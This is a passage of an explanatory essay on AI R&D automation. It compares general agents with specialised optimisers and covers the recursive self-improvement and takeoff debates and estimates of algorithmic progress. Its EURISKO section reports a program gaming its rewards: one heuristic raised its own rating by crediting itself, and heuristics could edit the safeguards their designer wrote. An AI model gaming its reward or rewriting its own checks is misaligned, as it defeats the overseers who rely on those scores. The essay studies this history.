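# Would general AI systems improve AI research better than specialised algorithm-improving tools?

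## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to build better ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Technical primer* (2026) that software agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers call this growing delegation AI R&D automation. Programs that automatically search for better algorithms existed before the language models behind today's chatbots. The largest gains might come from general models working on their own development, from narrow tools built for algorithm search, or from human researchers who use both.

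Two programs that work on the same file of code illustrate the contrast. In *autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a language model agent works on about 630 lines of code that train a much smaller language model on a single chip. A person writes the instructions and the agent edits the code, as Karpathy explained in an announcement reposted by Garry's List. The agent changes the code, trains the small model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change if the error fell. It may change the structure of the network, the rule that updates it, or any number in the file.

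The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) is much narrower. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) applied it to Karpathy's training script in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 hyperparameters, which are settings that people fix before training starts, such as the learning rate, and gave each an allowed range, such as 4 to 24 for the number of layers. TPE builds one statistical model of the values that have scored well and another of the rest, then tries values that are likely under the first and unlikely under the second. It cannot read the code or add to the 14 hyperparameters.

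Both programs try to lower the same score, which is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode a byte of text it was not trained on. Karpathy's starting configuration scores about 0.991, and the agent in the original project reduced this to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

### How people build a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its architecture determines how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how information moves between them. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which a routing component sends each fragment of text to a few sub-networks. *Understanding AI*, an online primer, gives the example of a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion of them on any one fragment.

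The training algorithm gives the network text, measures its error in predicting the next fragment (the loss), and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Poor text leads to poor predictions, so collecting and cleaning the data is a large job. Companies then train the model further on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code, and reinforce the kind of writing that led to correct answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this technique with several of the past year's gains in capability.

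AI systems are trained and run on specialised chips, at a speed that depends partly on kernels. A kernel is a small, heavily used piece of code that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an AI chip. A faster kernel can shorten every training run that uses it without changing the model's behaviour. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, running or experimenting on AI systems, and all of this work draws on a limited supply of it.

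The research process is all the work that produces a better AI system: choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, running it and judging results. Trying every idea on a full-size model would be too expensive, so researchers test ideas on small models and guess which results will hold at scale. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work between two jobs. Research engineers implement experiments, fix bugs and keep long runs from crashing. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Much of what a good scientist contributes is research taste, meaning judgment about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing.

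### General, specialised and hybrid systems

A general system is an AI model that can attempt most kinds of intellectual task, together with its scaffold, the software that lets it act by supplying tools, memory and a way of working. A specialised algorithm-improver is a system built only to search for better algorithms, settings, designs or code of one kind. It needs an evaluator, a program that scores each proposed solution automatically. A hybrid system, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, places a general model inside a purpose-built search procedure with an evaluator.

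There is no sharp line between these categories, and Ferreira and colleagues tested several systems along the range. In one arm of their experiments, a language model edits the training code freely. In another, the same model may only suggest values for the 14 listed settings, so a general model does a specialised tool's job. A third arm, Centaur, is a hybrid built around CMA-ES, a classical optimiser that draws each proposal from a bell-shaped distribution over the settings, then shifts and reshapes the distribution according to the scores. On 30% of trials, Centaur gives the language model the optimiser's proposal, the centre and shape of the distribution, and the recent results, and the model may substitute its own proposal.

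Even *autoresearch* is a borderline case. Its rule of keeping whatever lowers the error is a simple search procedure, and the error is an automatic score. It is more general than Centaur because Karpathy left more for the model to decide. A capable agent could also install TPE and run it. Any better learning rate would then be due partly to the agent, which saw that a search was worth doing, and partly to the optimiser, which did the searching. Knowing whether a system is labelled general or specialised is therefore little help in working out which part of it produced an improvement.

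### Three questions inside one

**Which kind of system finds better improvements on one given task, at equal cost?** This is the easiest question to test, but "equal cost" needs careful definition. Ferreira and colleagues gave every method 24 hours of training time on one chip and repeated each run three times. They excluded the language model's inference time because they wanted to compare the quality of the search, but someone paying for the runs would include it. The methods also differ in the human labour they need. A program extracted the 14 settings, but people who knew the field had to choose sensible ranges for them.

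**Which can take over more of the research process?** A specialised tool starts work after someone has chosen a goal, written an evaluator and listed what may vary. Karpathy's claim for agents has a similar limit. He wrote that a swarm of agents can pursue any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient stand-in such as training a smaller network (Fortune, 2026). Much research has no such metric. The research group Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI R&D and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are its staff's judgments, but the length of the list suggests how much of the work lies outside any one search.

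Coverage matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If half the work is automated, even an infinitely fast tool only doubles the overall pace. If nine tenths is automated, a tool that does its share ten times faster increases the overall pace by a factor of about 5.3. A modest system that covers most of the process can therefore speed up research more than an excellent one that covers a small part. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the work itself stays the same, which is only roughly true of research.

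**Where do gains at the frontier come from now?** The answer depends on what companies do with their best models, so neither a contest nor a capability test can settle it. An optimiser that wins every comparison may contribute little because nobody applies it to anything important, while an agent may contribute a great deal by writing huge quantities of ordinary code, even if it has no original ideas. Larger compute budgets can also produce progress that neither kind of system contributed to.

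Different versions of the question can therefore have different answers. It would be consistent to find that TPE tunes settings better than an agent does, that agents can handle far more of the research process, and that most recent progress still came from people with good ideas and more chips.

### Self-improvement, compute multipliers and takeoff

Interest in AI that improves AI goes back largely to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. In a passage that Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine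 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at everything, but his inference uses only its superiority at designing machines. A narrow system that surpassed people only at AI research would support the inference equally well. Good's argument favours general systems only if we add the premise that no person or machine can do AI research well without most other intellectual abilities. Good's "unquestionably" also depends on an unstated assumption, because a better machine can design a still better one, but the improvements might shrink from one round to the next.

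Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for the loop Good had in mind, in which an AI system improves the process that produces its successor, and the successor improves it further. *递归自我改进* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), distinguishes this from ordinary optimisation by two conditions. The change must carry over into the next round, and the improved system must then do that round's improving. A model that answers better because it spent longer thinking fails this test, since the next user gets the same model. TPE also fails, because it doesn't become a better optimiser however much it improves a language model. *autoresearch* in its original form fails because the model it trains has about 50 million parameters, far too few to run the agent.

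Usage of the term varies. AISI notes that people often reserve it for full automation, with no human intervention. Turing Post observes that most of today's "self-improving" agents change their prompts, tools and memory, but not the data, architecture and training methods that make the underlying model. Salvaggio raises the more fundamental objection that an automatic loop needs some signal to stand in for human judgment, and something has to produce that signal and revise it when it goes wrong. This objection is weak where a dependable evaluator exists but strong for the choice of research directions.

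A compute multiplier measures an improvement in method by the extra compute that would have given the same result. If the old method needs compute $C_{\text{old}}$ to reach a certain loss and the new one needs $C_{\text{new}}$, the multiplier is $C_{\text{old}}/C_{\text{new}}$, so a method that needs half the compute has a multiplier of 2. Improvements that do not interfere with one another multiply, so three gains of 1.25 come to almost 2. The measure gives a common unit for a new architecture, cleaner data and a better learning rate, whoever or whatever found them. However, its value can depend on scale. Some algorithms may help only in very large training runs, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) lists this possibility among the things that could slow automated research. A five-minute run on a small model would miss such algorithms, and might also favour tricks that stop working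 at larger scales.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Forecasters describe it by its speed and by how many actors share in it. Davidson distinguishes two claims that people often merge. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and the second is that progress will then accelerate until AI reaches superintelligence. The second claim requires more capable AI to supply more research labour, that labour to add to total research effort even when compute for experiments is scarce, and that effort to yield more capable AI.

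### What each kind of evidence could show

The historical record can show where past advances came from and whether earlier search tools produced methods that people went on to use. Capable agents did not exist for most of the period it covers, so it is better evidence about specialised tools than about general systems.

Head-to-head experiments can help answer the single-task question, since experimenters can give both systems the same starting point, budget and scoring method. But these experiments need a task with a quick evaluator, which is the kind of task specialised tools are designed for. A win for the general system would therefore be more informative than the expected win for the specialised tool. Experiments on hybrids should separate the contributions of the parts. Ferreira and colleagues ran CMA-ES alone and language models alone, and varied the share of trials in which the model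 made the proposal. Without such comparisons, a hybrid's success is evidence for the combination but not for either part.

Benchmarks of research ability help show how much of the research process general systems could take over. They can give early warning, because AI systems have a capability before companies adopt it. Toner and colleagues order the relevant tasks from engineering through conducting experiments to ideation and finally strategy, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for ideation or strategy. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, have since described one meant to test ideation, in which agents must discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that nobody knows how directly benchmark results translate into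 productivity once an AI system has to fit into a real organisation. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time and how R&D spending divides between people and machines.

Observation inside AI companies is the only direct evidence about where frontier gains come from now. It requires judging both the pace of progress and its cause, as a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy illustrates. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and must also find it plausible that AI's own research work is the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs. The pace is hard to measure, and the cause is even harder to establish because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. Outsiders also see only part of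 the record. According to Salvaggio, when the evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic in 2026, the company withheld the evidence that METR had found most useful.

Surveys can reach many more researchers than an investigation can. They can record which tasks researchers hand over to AI and how much uplift they perceive, meaning how many times faster or more productive they think they are with AI than without it. Their perception may be far from the real figure, and Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. Surveys of expectations have a different problem, which is that people can interpret the same evidence to fit opposing forecasts. This came up at Toner and colleagues' workshop, where people who expected slow progress could take models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress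 could blame missing software that someone would soon write.

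## The arguments for general systems and for specialised tools

Many of the arguments on both sides go back to a 2008 blog debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, later published it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for sudden, runaway improvement.) Both expected AI to help build better AI. They disagreed about whether one system could do most of this by itself, and about whether the improvement would come from general reasoning or from a large stock of particular tools and knowledge.

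### A system that can redesign itself

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could only play chess. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

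1. People have reinvested their discoveries in better tools and institutions, but never in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking.
2. An AI that is good at designing AI can reinvest in the equivalents of all of these, because its own software and hardware are among the things it knows how to improve.
3. A better designer finds later improvements faster, whereas a better product usually leaves its designer as it was.
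4. A system that can redesign itself should therefore improve much faster than human technology has.

Yudkowsky uses a number from nuclear physics to describe when such a loop sustains itself. In a reactor, $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, $k$ is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. The process dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a moderate outcome very unlikely. A summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) says the process would either flatline or "go foom", meaning improve explosively. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later essay on the dispute, quotes his argument that once a system's output feeds back into its own design, growth would stay at a familiar pace only if the law of diminishing returns were exactly right.

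His example of a narrow improver that runs out is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. An optimising compiler also makes the translated program faster. A programmer can write one in its own language and run it on itself, but the result is only a faster program that makes the same translations, so a second pass finds nothing new. In *Recursion Magic*, another post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky considers a more favourable case, in which the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation. A faster copy gets through more of them. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and the benefit scales with speed, the second pass brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. The gains form a series,

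$$0.2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^3 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.25,$$

so the compiler never becomes more than 25% faster than it was at the start. Here $k$ is 0.2.

The example shows that giving a system access to its own code is not enough for runaway improvement. It is much weaker evidence about narrow improvers in general, because Yudkowsky chose the 20% for illustration and calls the assumption of linear scaling unrealistic. A tool with a richer space to search might have a much higher $k$.

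Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion might start with a system that isn't fully general. He argues that natural selection produced human beings even though it can't plan or write a computer science paper, although it needed an enormous number of trials. A specialised programming AI with less general intelligence than a mouse might therefore make significant improvements to itself. But he also takes seriously the possibility that people would have to keep improving AI until it could do computer science about as well as they can, since mice would be bad at redesigning mice. His median guess in 2013 was that the starting point would be far beyond an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but well short of a fast, massively copied John von Neumann. Such a system could be excellent at computer science and poor at persuading people, so his argument, like Good's, requires generality only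 within AI research.

### EURISKO

The 2008 debate had one real example of a program that revised its own methods, EURISKO. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built it to discover new concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other knowledge, so a heuristic could operate on other heuristics or on itself.

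EURISKO became known for winning a war game. In the Traveller tournament, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that fill more than a hundred pages. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes how he added 146 concepts by hand, such as weapons, armour and damage, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the design, simulated battles between the old and new fleets, and looked for differences that might explain why the winner won. It turned these into candidate rules, checked them against earlier battles, and used the rules that passed to guide later changes. One rule was that the best choice is usually *nearly* extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow, heavily armoured ones with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different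 fleet.

EURISKO had Lenat's help. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and each morning Lenat went through the night's results, removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won without the other. EURISKO also had a battle simulator that could evaluate its designs reliably and with little computation. Many of its discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

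The self-improvement went less well. Whenever Lenat let EURISKO modify its own control code, the result was a bug. One new heuristic rose almost to the highest possible rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could edit any safeguard Lenat wrote, so he had to prevent them from modifying a small part of the code. After about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO had considered about a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory.

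Yudkowsky's explanation in *Recursion Magic* is that EURISKO lacked insight, by which he means the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes to itself were either blind or the product of simple rules, and they didn't lead to enough further changes. Lenat instead believed that the program could reason like a person if it had the kind of knowledge people have, according to Wolfram's *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). He then spent decades on Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common sense.

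The record fits both explanations, and Lenat himself offered a third. His earlier program AM had made mathematical discoveries by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. This worked because small changes to short Lisp programs often yield meaningful mathematics. When he applied the same operations to heuristics, which were large blocks of code, the results were terrible. They improved after he broke the heuristics into many small labelled parts, shrinking the average block from about 60 lines to 3. On this account, the decisive step was a better representation of the problem, and Lenat found most of it himself.

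EURISKO was only one program, and for a long time there was little evidence for its reported results. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that, as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed Lenat's results or even seriously tried to. EURISKO is reasonable evidence that a program can rewrite its own methods without runaway self-improvement, but it can't settle whether the program lacked general reasoning or sufficient knowledge.

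### Many tools and much content

Hanson took Lenat's side. A summary of his post *I Heart CYC* (2008) reports that he found plausible Lenat's theory that people overrate the architecture of an AI system and that, after a certain point, the work consists of giving it content. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his broader view that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general. He thinks most of the total value of tools comes from the more specific ones, and he sees no reason why innovations in intelligence should be different.

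If he is right, no single discovery makes an AI system much better at everything, and progress comes from many modest improvements that different people and firms make, then copy or sell. A project that improves its own AI is then competing with the combined output of everyone else, and would usually do better to buy what it needs. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, adds that very large single advances have been rare in the history of technology, as have techniques that improve abilities across the board and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. A local explosion needs all three together. However, these properties may not be independent, which makes the argument less decisive. A technique that sped up all of AI research would be more likely than most to produce a large jump, and its owner would have unusually good reasons to keep it secret.

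Yudkowsky's reply concerns how easily improvements spread. Poorer countries can grow quickly because they import knowledge produced elsewhere, whereas early humans kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because no human genes reached the chimpanzees. He expected AI projects to be more like the humans and chimpanzees, with incompatible designs and few published results. But he acknowledged that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and said this had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

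The two also argued about how much ordinary tools help people make better tools. Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and planned a team that would build tools for building better tools, did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a computer might make someone 10% better at such work, and that a mouse doesn't design better mice. Hanson thought 10% was far too low for office workers with modern computers, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only the part of the gain that people can reinvest in better tools, which is much smaller than the gain in office work. This is the right distinction, but neither man had measured anything, and the 10% was a guess that Yudkowsky described as generous.

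### Research as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI could improve AI very rapidly but denies that this requires a central self-improving agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes an alternative called comprehensive AI services, in which each service is a system that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. AI research consists of tasks, so services can automate it piece by piece. One of those tasks is developing new services. Once services can do this well, the collection can extend itself to any job people want done, and AI technology improves recursively without any single system rewriting itself.

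Drexler concludes that agents are among the things such a collection can produce, rather than what drives it. He also argues that by the time anyone can build a strongly self-modifying agent, services that do the same work will probably exist, so there will be less reason to want one.

Drexler's services may be broad as well as narrow, so his argument is not a defence of narrow systems in particular. He argues that a translation system can draw on extensive knowledge of the world and still only translate. He rejects the need for a single system with open-ended goals of its own. A language model that answers one research question and then stops would fit his scheme, although it is a general system in the sense used here.

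His later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, applies the idea to present-day machine learning. Researchers once derived by hand the formulas for adjusting a network's parameters, and had to do so again for each new family of models. Software such as Theano automated the job and let many more people enter the field. Better methods for tuning hyperparameters often need at most a tenth as many trials as a simple grid search. Each tool saves effort that people can use to make more tools, and coordinating the tools can itself be automated. Drexler therefore writes that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool." The same essay says that language models now provide a more integrated kind of generality, because they can understand a request, choose tools and judge results. His examples suggest that specialised tools produced most of the past improvement, and that general models are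 taking over the role of the people who connected those tools.

Richard Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI services will stay separate. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before a single superhuman system exists, but he thinks many difficult tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how one service would form the impression and another write the essay. People also use much the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once than to repeat them in every service. And when a designer fixes each module's role and connections in advance, the system tends to perform worse than one that learns its own internal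 organisation.

Someone must also combine the services, and Ngo argues that an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world to do this for unfamiliar tasks. He expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could also be made of bounded services. If so, they would disagree only about whether such a system would perform as well as a unified one, which people can test.

### Mediocre self-improvers come first

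Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, took up the gradualist side of the argument after Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports Christiano's central claim against Yudkowsky, that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. The claim doesn't depend on tools or content. When people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. A slightly worse AI researcher is still useful, so companies will use it. By the time an excellent one appears, its predecessors will already have sped up the field, and it will be competing with them rather than with unaided humans.

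Yudkowsky answers that some things have no useful inferior version, such as a nuclear bomb, which either explodes or doesn't. He also cites human evolution, in which the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other people, yet they were general enough for people to build a nuclear power station.

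Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology, so a small change could produce a large, sudden gain in those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and will take the easy gains as soon as they find them. This argument rightly convinced Alexander to put little weight on the comparison with chimpanzees. It removes one reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't show that there will be none. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

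*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that both sides expect an AI system with human-level ability at everything to improve very quickly. They disagree about the period before that. The argument about mediocre self-improvers doesn't specify what kind of system they are. They could be optimisers like TPE, the parameter-tuning program described earlier, or general agents that do every part of research rather badly. The difference matters because, by Amdahl's law, even excellent tools for a tenth of the work speed up the whole by no more than about 11%. For early acceleration to be large, as Christiano expects, the early improvers have to cover much of the research process.

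### General methods and agents in machine learning

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern repeated over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a simpler method that could use more computation overtook the program. In chess, deep search beat programs that tried to capture how good players think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Go and computer vision followed a similar path. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, and that search and learning can keep using more of it.

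The lesson counts against Cyc, and against the version of Hanson's view in which people have to supply content by hand. It counts less against the claim that content matters, because a language model gets much of its ability from an enormous quantity of human writing. Sutton's history suggests that a general learning method is the best way to absorb that writing.

A general method does not have to produce a general system. A program that learns Go by playing against itself uses a method that works for many games, but the trained program only plays Go. Automated search over network designs also fits Sutton's description. He argues for letting computation find the answer rather than having an expert write it down, and both a general agent and a specialised optimiser can use computation this way. His argument is also harder to apply to AI research, where every trial uses compute that researchers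 want for something else, so human knowledge that reduces the number of trials stays valuable as long as each trial takes a lot of compute.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs, which give people information and leave the action to them. His reason is economic: a person who has to read and approve every recommendation slows the system down. He also expects agents to become more intelligent. Learning involves many decisions, such as which data to study, how long to think about a problem, which experiment to run, how to design a network, and when to consult a database or run another program. A system that learns to take actions can learn to make these decisions well, while a pure tool has to wait for someone to make them.

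Gwern challenges Drexler directly, but only on agency. Agency is separate from generality: a system can act without being general, as a chess program does, or be general while doing little, like a chatbot that only answers questions. Drexler could accept that systems should learn to choose their own data and experiments, and treat each choice as another bounded task. Gwern's argument is strongest where the choices depend on one another, as when the result of one experiment determines which data to collect and whether the original question was worth asking. It is weaker where the success of a decision is hard to measure, because the agent then has little to learn from.

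### Would a general system simply use the narrow tools?

Specialised tools need far less computation than large language models to do the same job. TPE, for example, can suggest new settings in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Even a general system that was slightly better at choosing settings might leave the job to TPE and spend its own time on something that TPE can't do. Economists call this comparative advantage. The saving in computation matters most when trials are short, because a model that deliberates for a minute before each one-second trial wastes most of the time budget. When each trial occupies thousands of chips for a week, deliberation adds very little to the total, and a developer will use whatever makes the best suggestions.

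General systems may have an advantage in transfer, the use of knowledge from one task in another. Someone who knows why a training run became unstable can use that knowledge when choosing a learning rate, writing a kernel or deciding whether to believe a surprising result. EURISKO offers some evidence on how well knowledge transfers. Its rule about nearly extreme designs remained useful after the tournament rules changed. Its general strategies for games, which Lenat had derived from chess and bridge, also applied to Go, but EURISKO never played Go very well. The most general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, rarely produced anything useful, and Lenat found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation. That supports Hanson, although EURISKO had only a few hundred hand-written concepts in each field to transfer. A model trained on most of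 the published research on machine learning is a much better test of transfer.

The advantages of general agents and specialised tools are compatible, because an agent can run an optimiser whenever one is suitable. Gwern expects agents to do this, and Drexler expects people and AI systems to assemble specialised tools into automated workflows. Seeing an agent call a tool therefore doesn't by itself favour either view. The agent added little if a simple script that calls the same tools in a fixed order gets equally good results, and the optimiser wasn't essential if the agent does almost as well without it. The optimiser may well contribute most when someone has already defined the search, and the agent when the hard part is deciding what to search.

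### What would count in favour of each view

If Yudkowsky is right, improving a general system's ability to do research will make the next round of improvements come faster, even with the same compute and number of people. Steady gains would not be enough evidence for this, since the compiler also makes gains for a while. It would be especially strong evidence if a system got past an obstacle by changing how it searched, for example by inventing a better representation of the problem, as Lenat had to do for EURISKO. If a developer pulled steadily further ahead of competitors with similar resources, that would support Yudkowsky's claim that improvements can stay local.

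Hanson's view would be better supported if progress came instead from many modest techniques with different origins, if losing any one of them made little difference, and if competitors caught up within months. It would also be better supported if general models kept needing new data and custom tools for each part of AI research, and if improvement in one part did little for the others.

Drexler's view can be tested by comparing a well-organised set of bounded services with a unified agent on long research projects, using equally capable models for both, to see whether the services can match the agent. Ngo would expect the agent's lead to grow as projects get longer and harder to divide. If Christiano is right, measured uplift will rise in noticeable but unspectacular stages before AI can do the whole job. It would be strong evidence against his argument if AI systems improved for years without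 speeding up research, and the pace then jumped suddenly.

If Sutton's lesson extends to the research process, systems that learn how to do research should overtake hand-built procedures as compute grows, even where the procedures are ahead today. Testing this would require comparing the two at several increasing compute budgets, rather than just one, and counting the compute used to run the model, to see whether the gap closes.

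## Which past advances came from people and which from automated search

Language models improved greatly between 2012 and 2023 because developers used far more compute and found better ways to use it. Only the better methods can help us compare human researchers with automated search, so we first need to separate their effect from that of the growth in compute.

### How much came from better methods

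Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the split from published results. They gathered test scores for more than 400 language models, of which 231 came with enough information to use. The scores measure how well each model predicts English text. The researchers started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss $L$ from its number of parameters, $N$, and the amount of text it trains on, $D$. They then let the loss fall with the year of publication, $Y$, as well:

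$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y_0$ is a reference year, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to the data. If $a$ and $b$ are positive, a later model does better than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of text, so something other than scale must have improved.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. By their estimate, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Depending on which models they compared, 60–95% of the improvement in performance came from scale and 5–40% from better methods.

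This approach attributes every gain that scale doesn't explain to better methods, including gains from cleaner training text, and it can rarely isolate a single invention. The Transformer is an exception, because the data included 103 models that used it and 127 that didn't. Before 2017, the leading design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. A Transformer lets each fragment of text draw directly on all the earlier ones, and during training a chip can process a whole passage at once. Ho and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 7.2 for the Transformer, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 45.7. Because the multipliers for separate advances are multiplied together, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit, and the Transformer's share is $\log 7.2 / \log 22{,}000$, or about 20%.

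### Two large discoveries

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicts that a modern Transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Adding estimates from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into fragments raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

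The researchers therefore looked for inventions whose value grows with scale. They trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to about 29 million. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023.

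The Chinchilla rule is a second invention that became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found that the model and its training data should grow together, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

| Change | Compute multiplier at 2023 scale | Share of the total, by logarithm |
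|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Human researchers made both large discoveries. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, developed the Transformer. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and fitted curves to the results. This was a kind of systematic search, but the team chose the question and noticed that the accepted answer was wrong.

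The figure of 352 is much less certain than the 7.9 measured directly. The largest LSTM runs used under $10^{17}$ calculations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues found that the two discoveries would still account for most of the explained gains if the measured difference in slope were off by 25%. But their total is smaller than Ho and colleagues' by a factor of 6.5, and many smaller inventions could account for part of that gap.

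If the Transformer's contribution was anywhere near 352, it complicates Hanson's view that progress comes from many modest improvements. The Transformer was a very large single advance, but it did not put one company far ahead of the others, because Google published it and competitors adopted it.

Automated search usually tests its candidates on small models, so it can miss inventions of this kind, as *autoresearch* might in its five-minute runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a simple model of the extreme case. Let $A$ be the quality of the available algorithms, $T$ the training compute and $C$ the resulting capability. The usual assumption is $C = A \cdot T$, so that better algorithms help equally at every scale. In the extreme case,

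$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

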